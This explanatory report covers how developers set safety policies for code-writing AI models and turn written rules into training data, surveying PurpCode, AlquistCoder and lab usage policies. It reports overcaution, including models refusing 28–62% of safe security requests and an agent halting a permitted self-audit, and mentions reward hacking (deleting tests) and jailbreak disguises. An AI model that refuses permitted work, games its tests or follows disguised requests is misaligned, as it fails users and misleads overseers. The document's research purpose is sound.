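# Rule-based and learned safety policies for AI models that write code, and how rules become training data

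## What a safety policy for a coding model has to decide

A coding model is a large language model that writes, edits and explains software in response to requests in ordinary language. Programmers use them inside their editors, in chat, and increasingly as agents that carry out a whole task unattended. The developer of a coding model has to decide what the model may do, including whether it will write a program that steals passwords, whether it will probe a client's server for weaknesses, and what counts as safe code when it builds an ordinary web page. These decisions make up the model's safety policy. Some developers state the policy in words or code that a person can read and edit (written rules). In other cases the policy exists only as behaviour the model learned from labelled or preferred examples (a learned policy). Many working systems combine the two.

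### Malicious assistance and vulnerable code

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025), a method for training coding models on security rules, starts from two ways such a model can do damage. The model can give malicious assistance, meaning code or actionable instructions that help someone carry out a cyberattack. It can also produce vulnerable code, which works as the user wanted but contains a weakness an attacker could later exploit.

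A coding model should refuse to write a keylogger, a program that secretly records what a person types, for someone who wants to install it on a colleague's laptop. The program itself is the harm, so no safer version would satisfy the requester and protect the colleague, and refusing hardly affects honest users. The policy still has to decide how far the refusal extends. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), which assembled malicious-code requests for testing models, separates 1,554 prompts that ask for code from a comparison set of 388 that ask for knowledge. A model that refuses to write a keylogger may still explain how keyloggers work, which an antivirus engineer needs to know. For code itself, the paper argues that coding models should be held to a stricter standard of refusal than general chat assistants, because complying even once can do severe harm.

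Changing how readily a model refuses requests does not help with vulnerable code. Suppose a user wants a few lines of Python to load a settings file in YAML, a common plain-text format. Python's YAML library offers `yaml.load`, which in its permissive mode can let a malicious file run commands on the user's machine, and `yaml.safe_load`, which accepts only plain data. The user means no harm and may well not know the difference. If the model refuses, the user writes the code unaided and may well choose the unsafe function. The model should instead provide working code that uses `yaml.safe_load`. Replies like this require detailed knowledge of many software weaknesses. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types kept by the US non-profit MITRE, had 943 entries when Liu and colleagues wrote. They file the YAML example under CWE-20, improper input validation.

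Models do not reliably get these details right by default. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, attributes this to pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text from vast collections of public code. That code contains many flaws, including a pattern found in more than 1,700 projects that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. A model that imitates such code reproduces its weaknesses, even when it can describe them correctly if asked. Some studies in the survey found security flaws in about 40% of generated programs.

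Some users ask for weak code on purpose, which makes the two harms harder to tell apart. In one of Liu and colleagues' prompts, the user asks for a Python function that sends an email and reports whether it was delivered, and tells the model to leave out security measures. In their example reply, the model declines to write code that intentionally omits security. That choice is defensible, but their guidelines also allow a model to fulfil the safe part of a request, which here would be the same email function with an encrypted connection.

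### Dual-use requests

Security professionals attack systems with the owner's permission, so a defender's request and an attacker's may match word for word. A request that serves both is called dual-use. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows how a request can become more offensive in steps. A request to scan a private codebase for syntax errors has no offensive use. If the user instead asks for a scan for the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of serious web weaknesses, the answer helps an attacker a little and the owner a lot. If the user also asks the model to write an exploit for anything it finds, the model does the main technical work of an attack. If the user then asks it to find targets through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and run the exploit against them, the model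 carries out almost the whole attack.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) divides work on a software flaw into three phases. Security analysis explains the flaw. A proof of concept is a minimal input showing that the flaw is real and reachable. An exploit uses the flaw to achieve an offensive result, such as control of a server. For a 2016 flaw in the programming language PHP, a proof of concept crashes the program, while a public exploit opens a remote command line on the affected machine.

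Proofs of concept are the difficult phase for a policy because they vary so much in how far they help an attacker. Saebo and colleagues had three security experts rate each one on a four-step scale, where a higher score meant that less work remained before an attack. They then asked two open-weight models to build working exploits with and without the proof of concept. At the top step, having the proof of concept raised the successes of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks, and those of MiMo V2.6 Pro from 21 to 26. One step down, DeepSeek rose from 14 to 17 out of 24 and MiMo from 11 to 18. The researchers saw a jump in usefulness to an attacker between the second and third steps, so they drew their line between safe and risky there. A rule that bans or permits all proofs of concept will therefore misjudge many of them. Finer rules are difficult for a different reason, which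 is that experts disagree. Pairs of raters gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, and in about one pair in six their scores fell on opposite sides of the line.

Linder and colleagues advise against deciding such cases by the user's stated purpose. They describe a request to search cloud storage for files whose names suggest passwords, download them and clear the access logs. Three frontier models refused the request with one preamble and complied with another, although the actions were identical. Since an attacker can leave out any admission of harmful intent, they would have the policy judge the technical content of a request. They concede that an attacker can get around this by splitting an attack into many small requests that each look harmless.

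Developers have recently turned to another kind of evidence, the user's verified identity. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a request for a proof-of-concept exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a piece of web software. By default, GPT-5.5 declines and offers alternatives such as a version scanner or detection rules. For a vetted defender, it writes and documents the exploit. If the user then asks to test it against a live website, GPT-5.5 declines even for a vetted defender, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specialised authorised work, goes ahead. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* likewise sorts approved users into three tiers of access, and prohibits some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, in all of them. The wording of a request seldom establishes who is doing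 the work or under what authorisation. Verification matters because, according to Anthropic's 2026 account of the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, these two facts separate legitimate high-risk work from harmful work.

Wherever the developer draws the line, the model will refuse some legitimate requests and answer some harmful ones. Over-refusal means refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Saebo and colleagues tested seven closed models, and the five that refused every risky request also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. A jailbreak is a request disguised so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. The disguise may be stock text wrapped around the request, a rewording found by automated trial and error, or a conversation that starts innocently and escalates.

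### How a model acquires a policy

Developers can change a model's behavior after pre-training in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect requests, pair each with a good reply, and train the model to imitate the replies. For the YAML request, the good reply would contain `yaml.safe_load`.

Preference training uses two replies to the same request, one marked as better, and shifts the model towards the better one. Security flaws complicate this because they are often tiny. The safe and unsafe YAML replies may differ by five characters, so a training signal spread over the whole reply is too imprecise to teach the difference well. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes localized preference optimization, which concentrates the signal on the fragments that differ. The method cut security issues by 19–40%.

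In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Nobody has to write a reference answer, but much depends on the grader. For vulnerable code, the grader can be a static analyser, a program that searches code for known weakness patterns without running it. Static analysers are fast and consistent, but they cover only the patterns programmed into them. Amazon's CodeGuru, which Liu and colleagues used, documents 131 detectors for Python, far fewer than the number of entries in the CWE. Static analysers are also of little use against malicious assistance, since a keylogger may contain no vulnerabilities. For that, developers use human reviewers or an LLM judge, a language model that scores replies against written criteria.

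A model in training can learn to score well with a grader in ways that defeat the grader's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. In the survey's example, a model deletes the tests its code should pass. Heavy penalties for any possible weakness can also make a model refuse too many requests or write code that is safe but hardly useful.

### Two questions behind "rule-based versus learned"

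The phrase "rule-based versus learned" conflates two questions. The first is whether the developer expresses the policy as text or as examples. The second is whether a rule applied at run time or behaviour trained into the model enforces the policy when a request arrives. Five common arrangements differ on these questions.

| Arrangement | How the developer expresses the policy | What enforces it |
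|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | Text | The model, which receives the text with every request |
| Hand-coded filters | Program code | A program that runs on each request or reply |
| Rules turned into training data | Text, from which the developer produces examples | The model's trained behaviour |
| Guard classifier | Labelled examples or text | A separate model that runs on each request or reply |
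| Training on labelled examples alone | Examples | The model's trained behaviour |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's request. Rules placed there are easy to change, but they work only as far as the model has been trained to follow them. In one of Liu and colleagues' security tests, every model received the same general safety instructions in its system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote secure code in only 68% of cases, compared with 81% for PurpCode-32B, which Liu and colleagues had trained on security rules. The two models also differ in other ways, so the gap does not cleanly measure what training adds. Space in the prompt is also limited. Even when generating training data, Liu and colleagues judged the CWE too long to list in full and supplied only the entries relevant to each prompt.

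Hand-coded filters, such as a list of forbidden terms, come closest to rules in the everyday sense. Anyone who can read the code can work out what they will block. But because these filters are literal, they let paraphrases through and block a malware analyst who uses a forbidden term. In *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, Sahai, Goyal and colleagues (2025) discouraged competitors from relying on many such rules.

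According to Linder and colleagues, the current practice for refusals is to turn rules into training data. The developer starts with a detailed written policy, derives human and synthetic examples from it, and trains the model on those examples. The model can then respond to requests without being given the full policy. A developer can also train a model on labelled examples alone, with no written policy. Liu and colleagues say earlier work on secure code generation took this approach, training models on contrasting secure and insecure samples from which they had to infer what made code secure.

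A guard classifier can get its policy from written text or from training examples. *LPG* (2026), a paper on the design of such classifiers, contrasts models trained on a fixed list of categories, which are fast, with newer ones that take a written policy at run time and need no retraining when the policy changes. In October 2025 OpenAI released a guard model of the newer kind, gpt-oss-safeguard, whose users can revise a policy by editing its text. OpenAI acknowledges in the accompanying technical report that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples could still outperform it, and that reading the policy on each run takes time and computing power.

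### What rules and learned behaviour each give up

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, describes the basic trade-off between rules and judgment. Clear rules are transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. But they don't cover every situation, and following them rigidly can do harm when they no longer serve their goal. Judgment adapts to new cases but is less predictable and harder to evaluate. Anthropic generally prefers judgment, and keeps firm rules for cases where errors would have severe consequences or where the lack of a rule would invite manipulation.

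Malicious assistance fits that description of where rules belong. Rules also suit much of secure coding, though for a different reason. Choosing between `yaml.load` and `yaml.safe_load` for an untrusted file, for example, depends on a fact that is easy to write down. Judgment is most useful for dual-use requests, which are also where an outsider would most want to know how the model is judging.

It is hard to find out what a learned policy bases its refusals on. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) had to work backwards from the refusals of three 2024 models. They trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. Classifiers using attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation together scored 0.572, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those using a numerical summary of each request's overall meaning scored 0.827. The models had apparently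 learned to refuse requests in some region of meaning close to harmful content, but the researchers could not determine what defines that region.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses the company's public description of intended model behaviour, argues for writing rules down. If the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, people could not debate which content a model should refuse, and the model would decide. Published rules also let users tell a fault from an intended behaviour. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully match the text. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and it can never cover every case. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in situations unlike those it trained on. A developer who turns rules into training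 data can therefore read and edit the text, but has to retrain and test the model to learn what an edit has changed.

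## How written policies sort content into allowed and disallowed

Liu and colleagues, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, published the whole policy behind PurpCode, so readers can check how it would sort a given request. The policy has two versions. The long version contains definitions, lists of disallowed and allowed content, notes on the code weaknesses relevant to each request, and steps for reaching a decision. The researchers gave it to a model that writes training replies. The short version is the system prompt that PurpCode receives during training. It keeps the two lists but drops the definitions and decision steps.

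### PurpCode's definitions and lists

The long version starts by defining malicious cyberactivity as the use of code, tools or actionable steps that can serve to create malware, vulnerabilities or exploits, or to commit illegal acts such as hacking, data theft and denial of service (overloading a system until it stops responding). It then defines a malicious request as one where the code, tool or task could enable such activity "in MOST contexts". This second definition adds that malicious intent may emerge over several turns of a conversation, even if the early turns look harmless.

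The lists then sort the content of the model's replies, with D marking disallowed items and A marking allowed ones.

| Item | What it covers |
|---|---|
| D0 | Code or scripts that could enable malicious cyberactivity |
| D1 | Vulnerable code, meaning code that breaks security best practice and has CWE weaknesses |
| D2 | Explanations of how to conduct malicious cyberactivity, "including identifying code vulnerabilities" |
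| A0 | Scripts for benign, risk-free tasks that neither involve cybersecurity nor enable malicious cyberactivity |
| A1 | Fully secure code with no CWE weaknesses |
| A2 | Benign explanations of general security knowledge, without details that help someone practise an attack |
| A3 | Explanations of code snippets, with the same limit on detail |

Liu and colleagues included the allowed items to prevent over-refusal. A2 makes clear that a model may answer a question about how ransomware spreads, which a policy containing only prohibitions would not show.

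The model first examines the user's intent, looking for deception such as a fake educational purpose. It then checks whether the user has explicitly asked for disallowed content and whether any code the user supplied contains a vulnerability. If either is true, the model refuses immediately. Otherwise it plans a reply and reviews each part for risk. Finally, it may answer in full, refuse with a one-sentence explanation, or help with the safe part of the request and decline the rest.

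### Defensive work in the gaps

Suppose a system administrator wants a script that reads a server's logs and reports repeated failed logins. The script is benign and enables no attack, but A0 does not cover it because it involves cybersecurity. A2 and A3 cover only explanations. That leaves A1, which concerns how well the code is written, not its purpose. If matching one allowed item is enough, the script is allowed as secure code. But a carefully written keylogger would also meet A1, and only D0 would disallow it. The lists do not specify how the items combine, so a reader cannot tell whether the administrator's script is allowed or just unmentioned. The same uncertainty affects firewall settings, intrusion alerts and most other tools that defenders write.

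D2 has a more damaging ambiguity. On a narrow reading, it bars explanations of how to find vulnerabilities as part of an attack. On a broad reading, it treats finding vulnerabilities as malicious in itself and bars the model from explaining to programmers what is wrong with their own code. The broad reading would rule out ordinary code review and is hard to reconcile with the decision steps, which require the model to audit any code the user supplies.

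The words "could enable" make D0 broad, since a script that opens a network connection or copies files could enable an attack in some context. The definition of a malicious request narrows this with its "MOST contexts" threshold, but the short version omits that definition, so PurpCode is trained with the broader wording.

The ban on vulnerable code has clearer limits, but it restricts teaching. A lecturer might ask for a web form that is open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into the form runs as a database command, next to a corrected version. Under the policy, the model can supply the corrected version and describe the flaw, but it cannot show the flawed code. The stated reason is that static analysers will check every snippet, so no unsafe code may appear, even in a part of the program that never runs. An analyser cannot distinguish a labelled bad example from code meant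 for use, and the rule appears to reflect that limitation more than any view that teaching examples do harm. Liu and colleagues use such examples to teach the model. Their notes on command injection show an unsafe line, `subprocess.run("ls -1", shell=True)`, followed by a safe one, `subprocess.run(["ls", "-1"])`, which runs the same program without passing text through a command shell.

The policy also gives conflicting guidance on repairing code. If a developer pastes in a login function with an injection flaw and asks for a fix, the decision steps, followed literally, lead to a refusal because the supplied code is vulnerable. But the option of helping with the safe part would allow the fix, since the corrected function would contain nothing disallowed. A model writing training replies could justify either response, and PurpCode would then learn from whichever replies passed checking.

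A hostile purpose can make an innocent-looking request malicious, but no clause permits disallowed content on the grounds of a legitimate purpose or the owner's permission. In the example request that accompanies the long version, a user asks for a program that passes incoming text to a system shell, and says the text needs no checking because it comes from trusted internal devices. D1 makes no exception for that claim.

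Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the lists alone did not prevent over-refusal. On a CyberSecEval test of legitimate requests that a model might wrongly refuse, the 32-billion-parameter model answered 84.4% before training and 62.5% after the supervised stage that taught it the rules. The figure rose to 92.7% after reinforcement learning, which included basic security questions for which a refusal earned no reward. The drop after the supervised stage is what one would expect from a policy with broad prohibitions and narrow permissions, though it may have other causes, such as the small number of examples in that stage.

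The paper's own over-refusal test, XSCode, reveals little about whether the model refuses requests for defensive tools. Its prompts ask for standard software features in language that sounds risky. The instructions for writing these prompts exclude scanners, detectors and fuzzers (programs that feed software unusual input to find faults) because such tools can be dual-use. The model answered 93.5% of XSCode requests after reinforcement learning, but that score does not cover requests from the administrators and testers whom the allowed list leaves out.

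### Usage rules at the large laboratories

The large AI companies also publish rules on cyber misuse, addressed mostly to customers. These usage policies cover what people may do with a product, while PurpCode's policy covers what a reply may contain. A usage policy can therefore depend on facts that never appear in the conversation, such as who owns a server.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* relies heavily on such facts. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the German site KIberblick in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026). Its section on computer systems lists eight prohibited activities. Six are prohibited only when unauthorised, including discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities, bypassing security controls, and building tools that compromise many systems at once. The other two, creating or distributing malware and conducting denial-of-service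 attacks or building tools for them, have no such condition.

Anthropic then adds an exception to the whole section. It allows security research, testing and tool development on systems that users own or operate, or with the system owner's authorisation. It also allows work under a vulnerability disclosure policy or an authorised bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. All of this activity must comply with the law. Read literally, the exception covers even the two unconditional items, so a company could build a tool to overload its own server. Anthropic also warns that its automated safeguards may block permitted work, and that a block does not in itself mean the user broke the rules.

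OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover the subject in a single line, which bars customers from using the company's services for the destruction, compromise or breach of "another's system or property", including malicious or abusive cyber activity. The word "another's" implies that customers may test their own systems, but OpenAI does not state this as an exception. A separate item bars "unsolicited safety testing" without specifying whose systems it covers. OpenAI may also grant exceptions to particular partners, case by case.

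Microsoft's AI division published a broader draft policy, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, on 14 September 2026 and opened it to public consultation. Its guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI", according to *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Microsoft linked the timing partly to recent large-scale hacking campaigns in which attackers used AI agents. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond, as Eric Revell reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). A security tester therefore cannot rely on it to predict what current models will do.

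### OpenAI's move towards values

OpenAI's Model Spec is more like PurpCode's policy, because it describes how the model itself should behave. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The main reason, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models are becoming more capable and taking more consequential actions. They therefore need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

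According to the revised Spec, a model that follows instructions only literally will fail people in the cases nobody anticipated, where its abilities matter most. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. OpenAI therefore wants the model to point out overlooked consequences and leave the decision to the person.

The rules themselves changed less than the new structure suggests. Newsroom America reported in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) that OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style, but that harm minimisation still includes respect for firm safety boundaries. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged. The order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users is also essentially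 the same. Mowshowitz thinks the Spec still consists of rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character.

Two of the additions are relevant to security work. A new subsection explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what a person intends. That could help a user whose earlier messages show that they maintain the server they want to test. The Spec also directs the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation or evaluation. The model should therefore not be less careful with a live server just because a user calls it a practice machine.

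OpenAI is still exploring new training methods to help models absorb the principles in its revised guidelines, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites Reuters. A value such as care is harder to turn into training examples than a ban on keyloggers, because people must first agree on what care requires in each case.

### One server check under three policies

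Suppose a user runs a website built with React Server Components, the web software in OpenAI's example of a published flaw, and asks for a script to check whether the flaw affects their own server. A model could write at least three kinds of script. A version check compares the installed version with the affected versions. A remote probe sends the server a harmless request and looks for a response that only a vulnerable server would give. An exploit test uses the flaw to run a command on the server.

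The table applies the published wording to each script, and to the same remote probe aimed at a stranger's server.

| Script and target | Liu and colleagues (PurpCode) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version check, own server | Unclear | Permitted | Outside the ban |
| Remote probe, own server | Probably disallowed | Permitted | Outside the ban |
| Exploit test, own server | Disallowed | Permitted, though safeguards may block it | Outside the ban |
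| Remote probe, stranger's server | Disallowed | Prohibited without authorisation | Probably prohibited |

Like the administrator's log script, the version check involves cybersecurity, so A0 in PurpCode's policy excludes it, and it qualifies only as securely written code. The remote probe "could enable" hacking because it works against any address. The exploit test clearly falls under D0. These results are the same even though the user owns the server.

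Under Anthropic's policy, whether a script is allowed depends on who owns the target machine. All three scripts are acceptable on the user's own machine, but even a harmless probe of a stranger's server is an attempt to discover vulnerabilities without authorisation. OpenAI's wording gives similar but less certain results. A probe that breaks nothing may not count as a breach, but it could count as abusive activity or unsolicited testing. The policies also differ on rented cloud servers. Anthropic's exception covers systems that users "own or operate", which includes a rented server, whereas a customer reading OpenAI's wording might wonder whether the server is "another's".

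Models do not always follow these verdicts. GPT-5.5 declines by default to write the React exploit, so in practice technique matters as well as ownership. KIberblick describes a similar mismatch at Anthropic. A developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for simple flaws in the developer's own project. It found one that took a single line to fix, and then the cyber safeguards stopped the work, although the usage policy allows it. This is one person's account, and it does not identify the model involved.

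### What makes a category usable for training

A developer turning a usage rule into training data has to decide how the rule applies to every example, so unclear wording leads to inconsistent labels. If one annotator allows a request for a port scanner and another refuses a nearly identical one, the model is trained on contradictory examples. It may then learn to rely on something easier to detect, such as alarming vocabulary.

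A category therefore needs clear boundaries. PurpCode's ban on vulnerable code comes closest, because a static analyser always returns the same result for the same code, even if it misses some weaknesses. "Could enable malicious cyberactivity" is much harder to apply consistently. Finer distinctions help only if people can agree on them, and the security experts who rated proofs of concept for Saebo and colleagues often could not. An observable feature of the reply, such as whether the code triggers a flaw or only reports a version number, is easier to label than how useful the code would be to an attacker.

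Each disallowed case also needs an allowed one close to it. Liu and colleagues' two `subprocess` lines are a good pair because they perform the same task and differ in the feature the model has to learn. The script in A0 sorts holiday photographs, so it differs from the exploit in D0 in almost every respect, and a model trained on that contrast could learn to refuse anything connected with security. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec. In many of them, several considerations support the same answer, so they do not teach a model what to do when the considerations conflict.

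The policy must also state how intent and context affect the verdict. For the server check, the developer has to decide how much weight to give the words "my own server". The model could ignore the claim, as Linder and colleagues recommend, or accept it unless something in the conversation contradicts it. The developer could also verify the user outside the conversation, through an access programme for security professionals. The training examples have to apply the choice consistently. They should include the same request with and without the claim, with different replies if the claim counts and matching replies if it doesn't.

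A clause for the server check might allow scripts that read version or configuration data to report whether a named, published flaw is present, and disallow code that triggers the flaw. Both rules would apply whether or not the user claims to own the server. Two annotators could apply the clause without knowing anything about the user, and it would produce closely matched examples, such as a version check and an exploit test for the same React flaw. It would not settle the case of the remote probe, which reads no version data and may or may not trigger the flaw, so the developer would have to decide that case before anyone could label it.

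## Generating requests from the rules

A written rule covers a whole category of requests, but training requires individual requests, usually tens of thousands of them. Developers have other language models write most of these, using the rules to guide the writing and to choose which requests to keep. Three university teams published detailed accounts of how they did this for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge of 2024–25, in which some teams built safe coding models and others attacked them. Their projects were PurpCode, AlquistCoder (Czech Technical University in Prague), and HokieTokie (Virginia Tech).

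### Finding flawed code

For the ban on vulnerable code, Liu and colleagues started from code and worked back to requests. A flawed function shows the task, the libraries and the mistake, while a CWE title such as "improper input validation" gives little idea of what the programmer was trying to do. They therefore collected Python snippets that might be flawed and kept those in which the static analyser CodeGuru confirmed a weakness.

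| Source | Snippets collected | Confirmed as flawed | Share confirmed | CWEs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software | 8,005 | 1,934 | 24.2% | 81 |
| Existing research datasets | 64,685 | 2,869 | 4.4% | 4 more |
| Rule2Code | 19,284 | 2,485 | 12.9% | 5 more |
| Total | 91,974 | 7,288 | 7.9% | 90 |

For each OSV entry, the researchers found the code change that fixed the flaw and took the version from just before it. CodeGuru confirmed only a quarter of these snippets as flawed, even though the database listed a flaw for every one, partly because it misses some flaws. Some snippets may also have lost the surrounding code that made them dangerous.

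The research datasets had a much lower yield because most of their code was in other languages, such as C and C++. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, translated about 58,000 of these snippets into Python, and only 3% of the translations contained a confirmed weakness. Many C flaws involve memory handling that Python does automatically, so they probably disappeared in translation.

Both sources consist mainly of common mistakes, so they leave gaps where published code seldom breaks a rule, as with CodeGuru's rules about Amazon's cloud services. Rule2Code fills such gaps by generating code from the rule itself. It gives DeepSeek-R1 the documentation of a CWE entry or an analyser rule, which explains the weakness and includes code examples, and asks for a Python program that breaks the rule in a way CodeGuru will detect. The programs that passed the check added five CWEs and triggered 16 CodeGuru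 detectors that the other sources had not. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) describes a related method, in which a frontier model first writes code with a known weakness and then a corrected version. It uses this method because frontier models asked directly for code did not always write it securely.

The 90 CWEs are 3.3 times as many as in the next-broadest dataset in Liu and colleagues' comparison, but less than a tenth of the full catalogue. The most common include command injection and resource leaks, such as when a program fails to close a file after an error.

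### Turning flawed code into requests

Vul2Prompt, the next step, generates requests that are likely to lead a model to make the same mistake. It gives DeepSeek-R1 a flawed snippet, an explanation of the weakness and a strategy for writing the request, then prompts it over several rounds for requests that differ from earlier ones. This produced about 69,000 requests, more than nine per snippet.

About 26,000 of the requests describe a programming task. If the snippet runs a system command unsafely, for example, an implicit request asks for a function that runs a command without specifying how, so a secure answer would fully satisfy the user. An explicit request requires `os.system`, a Python function that is open to command injection, so it conflicts with the policy. Another 21,000 requests give the model the harmless beginning of a program to finish, and the most obvious continuation contains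 the weakness.

The remaining 21,000 supply flawed code and ask the model to edit or extend it. Liu and colleagues call some of these pseudo-attacks because they only ask the model to repeat the flawed code or fix part of it. Repeating code that the user already has adds no harm, but the analyser still flags the reply. The researchers neither encouraged nor discouraged such requests, so a user who wants comments added to an old function could resemble an attacker in the training data.

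### Collecting malicious requests

No tool like the analyser exists for malicious assistance, so Liu and colleagues gathered existing requests. Some came from real conversations with language models, including collections drawn from Discord and Reddit. These conversations cover all kinds of subjects, so the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 to pick out the ones relevant to cyberattacks. The rest came from datasets that experts or language models had written to test safety. Removing near-duplicates left 24,000 requests.

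They then had another model sort the requests into ten categories of attack. The real requests were heavily skewed towards intrusion, or getting into systems, while the expert and synthetic ones were spread more evenly. This is unsurprising, because people who design tests try to fill every category and ordinary users ask for whatever they want. Real users also state their goals in plain language, while synthetic requests are full of technical terms and unusual targets. A model trained only on real requests would see few examples of the rarer attacks, and one trained only on synthetic requests might fail to recognise a blunt question from an amateur.

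The filter for real conversations broadly selected requests that could be used for malicious cyberactivity or give "indirect help" to it. This is a lower bar than the policy's own test, which is whether a request would enable such activity in most contexts. A professional's request for a network scanner would probably be collected as malicious. The filter also let in requests that have little to do with code. One published sample is about avoiding the authorities while dealing in illegal substances online.

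Liu and colleagues also generated disguised versions of some requests for both kinds of harm, 27,000 as single messages and 6,500 as longer conversations. A disguise changes how a request looks but not its purpose, so the right decision stays the same. Training on both the original and disguised versions should teach a model to judge requests by their purpose. But they used only the single-message versions in reinforcement learning, so that training covers gradual escalation across a conversation less well.

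### AlquistCoder's task families

PurpCode's pipeline is built around particular sources of code. Kobza, Černý and colleagues, in *AlquistCoder* (2025), set out a more general scheme that can produce almost any kind of request. They divide their data into task families, such as algorithmic problems, vulnerable code and malicious requests. Each family is a triple,

F = (C, S, P),

where C is a set of constitutions, S a set of seeds and P a set of prompt templates. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers inspired the scheme and its vocabulary, but a constitution here is simply a list of options along one dimension, such as programming topics or CWE categories. A seed is an example request or the outline of a conversation. A template is an instruction with blanks for a seed and for one option from each constitution.

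Choosing these parts is the design step. In the amplify step, a program fills a template p with a seed s and options c₁ to cₙ, which gives a complete instruction:

z = p(s, c₁, …, cₙ).

A language model then writes a request from z. The researchers set the model's sampling temperature high, so that its output would vary more.

Suppose a developer wants requests about handling files and has three seeds: a one-line question, a bug report and a request with code attached. One constitution lists five topics (uploads, logs, backups, settings files and spreadsheets), and another lists four settings (a school, a clinic, a shop and a bank). With one template, using every combination once gives 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 instructions, one of which would ask for a bug report about log files at a shop. A sixth topic would add 12 more. Requests are therefore easy to generate in large numbers, but many of the 60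 will need the same secure code whether the user works at a school or a bank.

The refine step removes bad and repeated requests. A judge model checks each request and corrects it if necessary. For difficult problems the judge is DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers discard any problem that takes it more than 15,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, because they assume it cannot be solved. Two filters then look for duplicates. The first divides the number of text fragments that two requests share by the number of distinct fragments across both, and treats a score of 0.9 or more as a duplicate. For example, if two requests contain 20 distinct fragments and share 19, they score 0.95 and one is removed. The second filter compares numerical summaries of the requests' meaning, with a threshold of 0.95. These thresholds remove only near-copies, so the school and bank versions of a request might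 well survive.

Finally, the researchers read 200 random samples from each dataset. In one early batch of coding conversations, the user chatted about other things for four turns and asked for code only in the fifth, a pattern that a model could have learned by accident. When they found a fault like this, they rewrote the template and generated the data again.

The scheme suits vulnerable code well because the constitutions are security topics and CWE categories, so the developer can see which combinations the data covers. For each pair of topic and category, one model writes a flawed snippet and another writes a question that a user might ask about it. The family for malicious requests has no constitutions. Mistral Large, a model with weak safeguards, wrote variations on examples from a public dataset, so the range of attacks depends on that dataset. These requests are also limited to a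 single message, because public models' safeguards made longer malicious conversations hard to generate. A separate family partly makes up for these limits by covering subjects from general programming to security and adding disguised variants. A judge corrects the label of each request in this family as benign, sensitive or malicious.

A later journal version by Kobza, Černý and colleagues (2026), also titled *AlquistCoder*, applies the scheme to Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The team has released much of its data through CIIRC-NLP's *AlquistCoder-1*, a public collection that includes 140,000 fine-tuning examples. According to Czech Technical University's *Model Card for AlquistCoder (DPO)* (2025), the trained model wrote vulnerable code in 15.09% of cases on the team's own VulnBench test, compared with 49.69% for Phi-4-mini before training. On a public test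 of requests for help with cyberattacks, 39.40% of its replies still counted as malicious when it ran without a separate guard classifier. The model's better performance on secure coding than on cyberattack requests fits the design of the data, though other parts of the training may also have contributed.

### Working from catalogues and failures

The HokieTokie team took its categories from existing catalogues (Zeng, Dabas and colleagues, *Data is All You Need (Almost)*, 2025). For vulnerable code, they used CodeGuru's list of more than 100 types of flaw. Given a type, a model wrote a flawed snippet and a fixed one, then a request that a user might have made to get the flawed version. For malicious requests, they used 83 techniques from the industrial control systems section of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and generated 3,320 direct requests, an average of 40 per technique. Using a catalogue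 makes it easy to check that the data covers every item listed, but the data will have the same emphasis as the catalogue. The ATT&CK section includes suppressing a factory's alarms, although a coding assistant is more likely to receive requests about websites and office computers.

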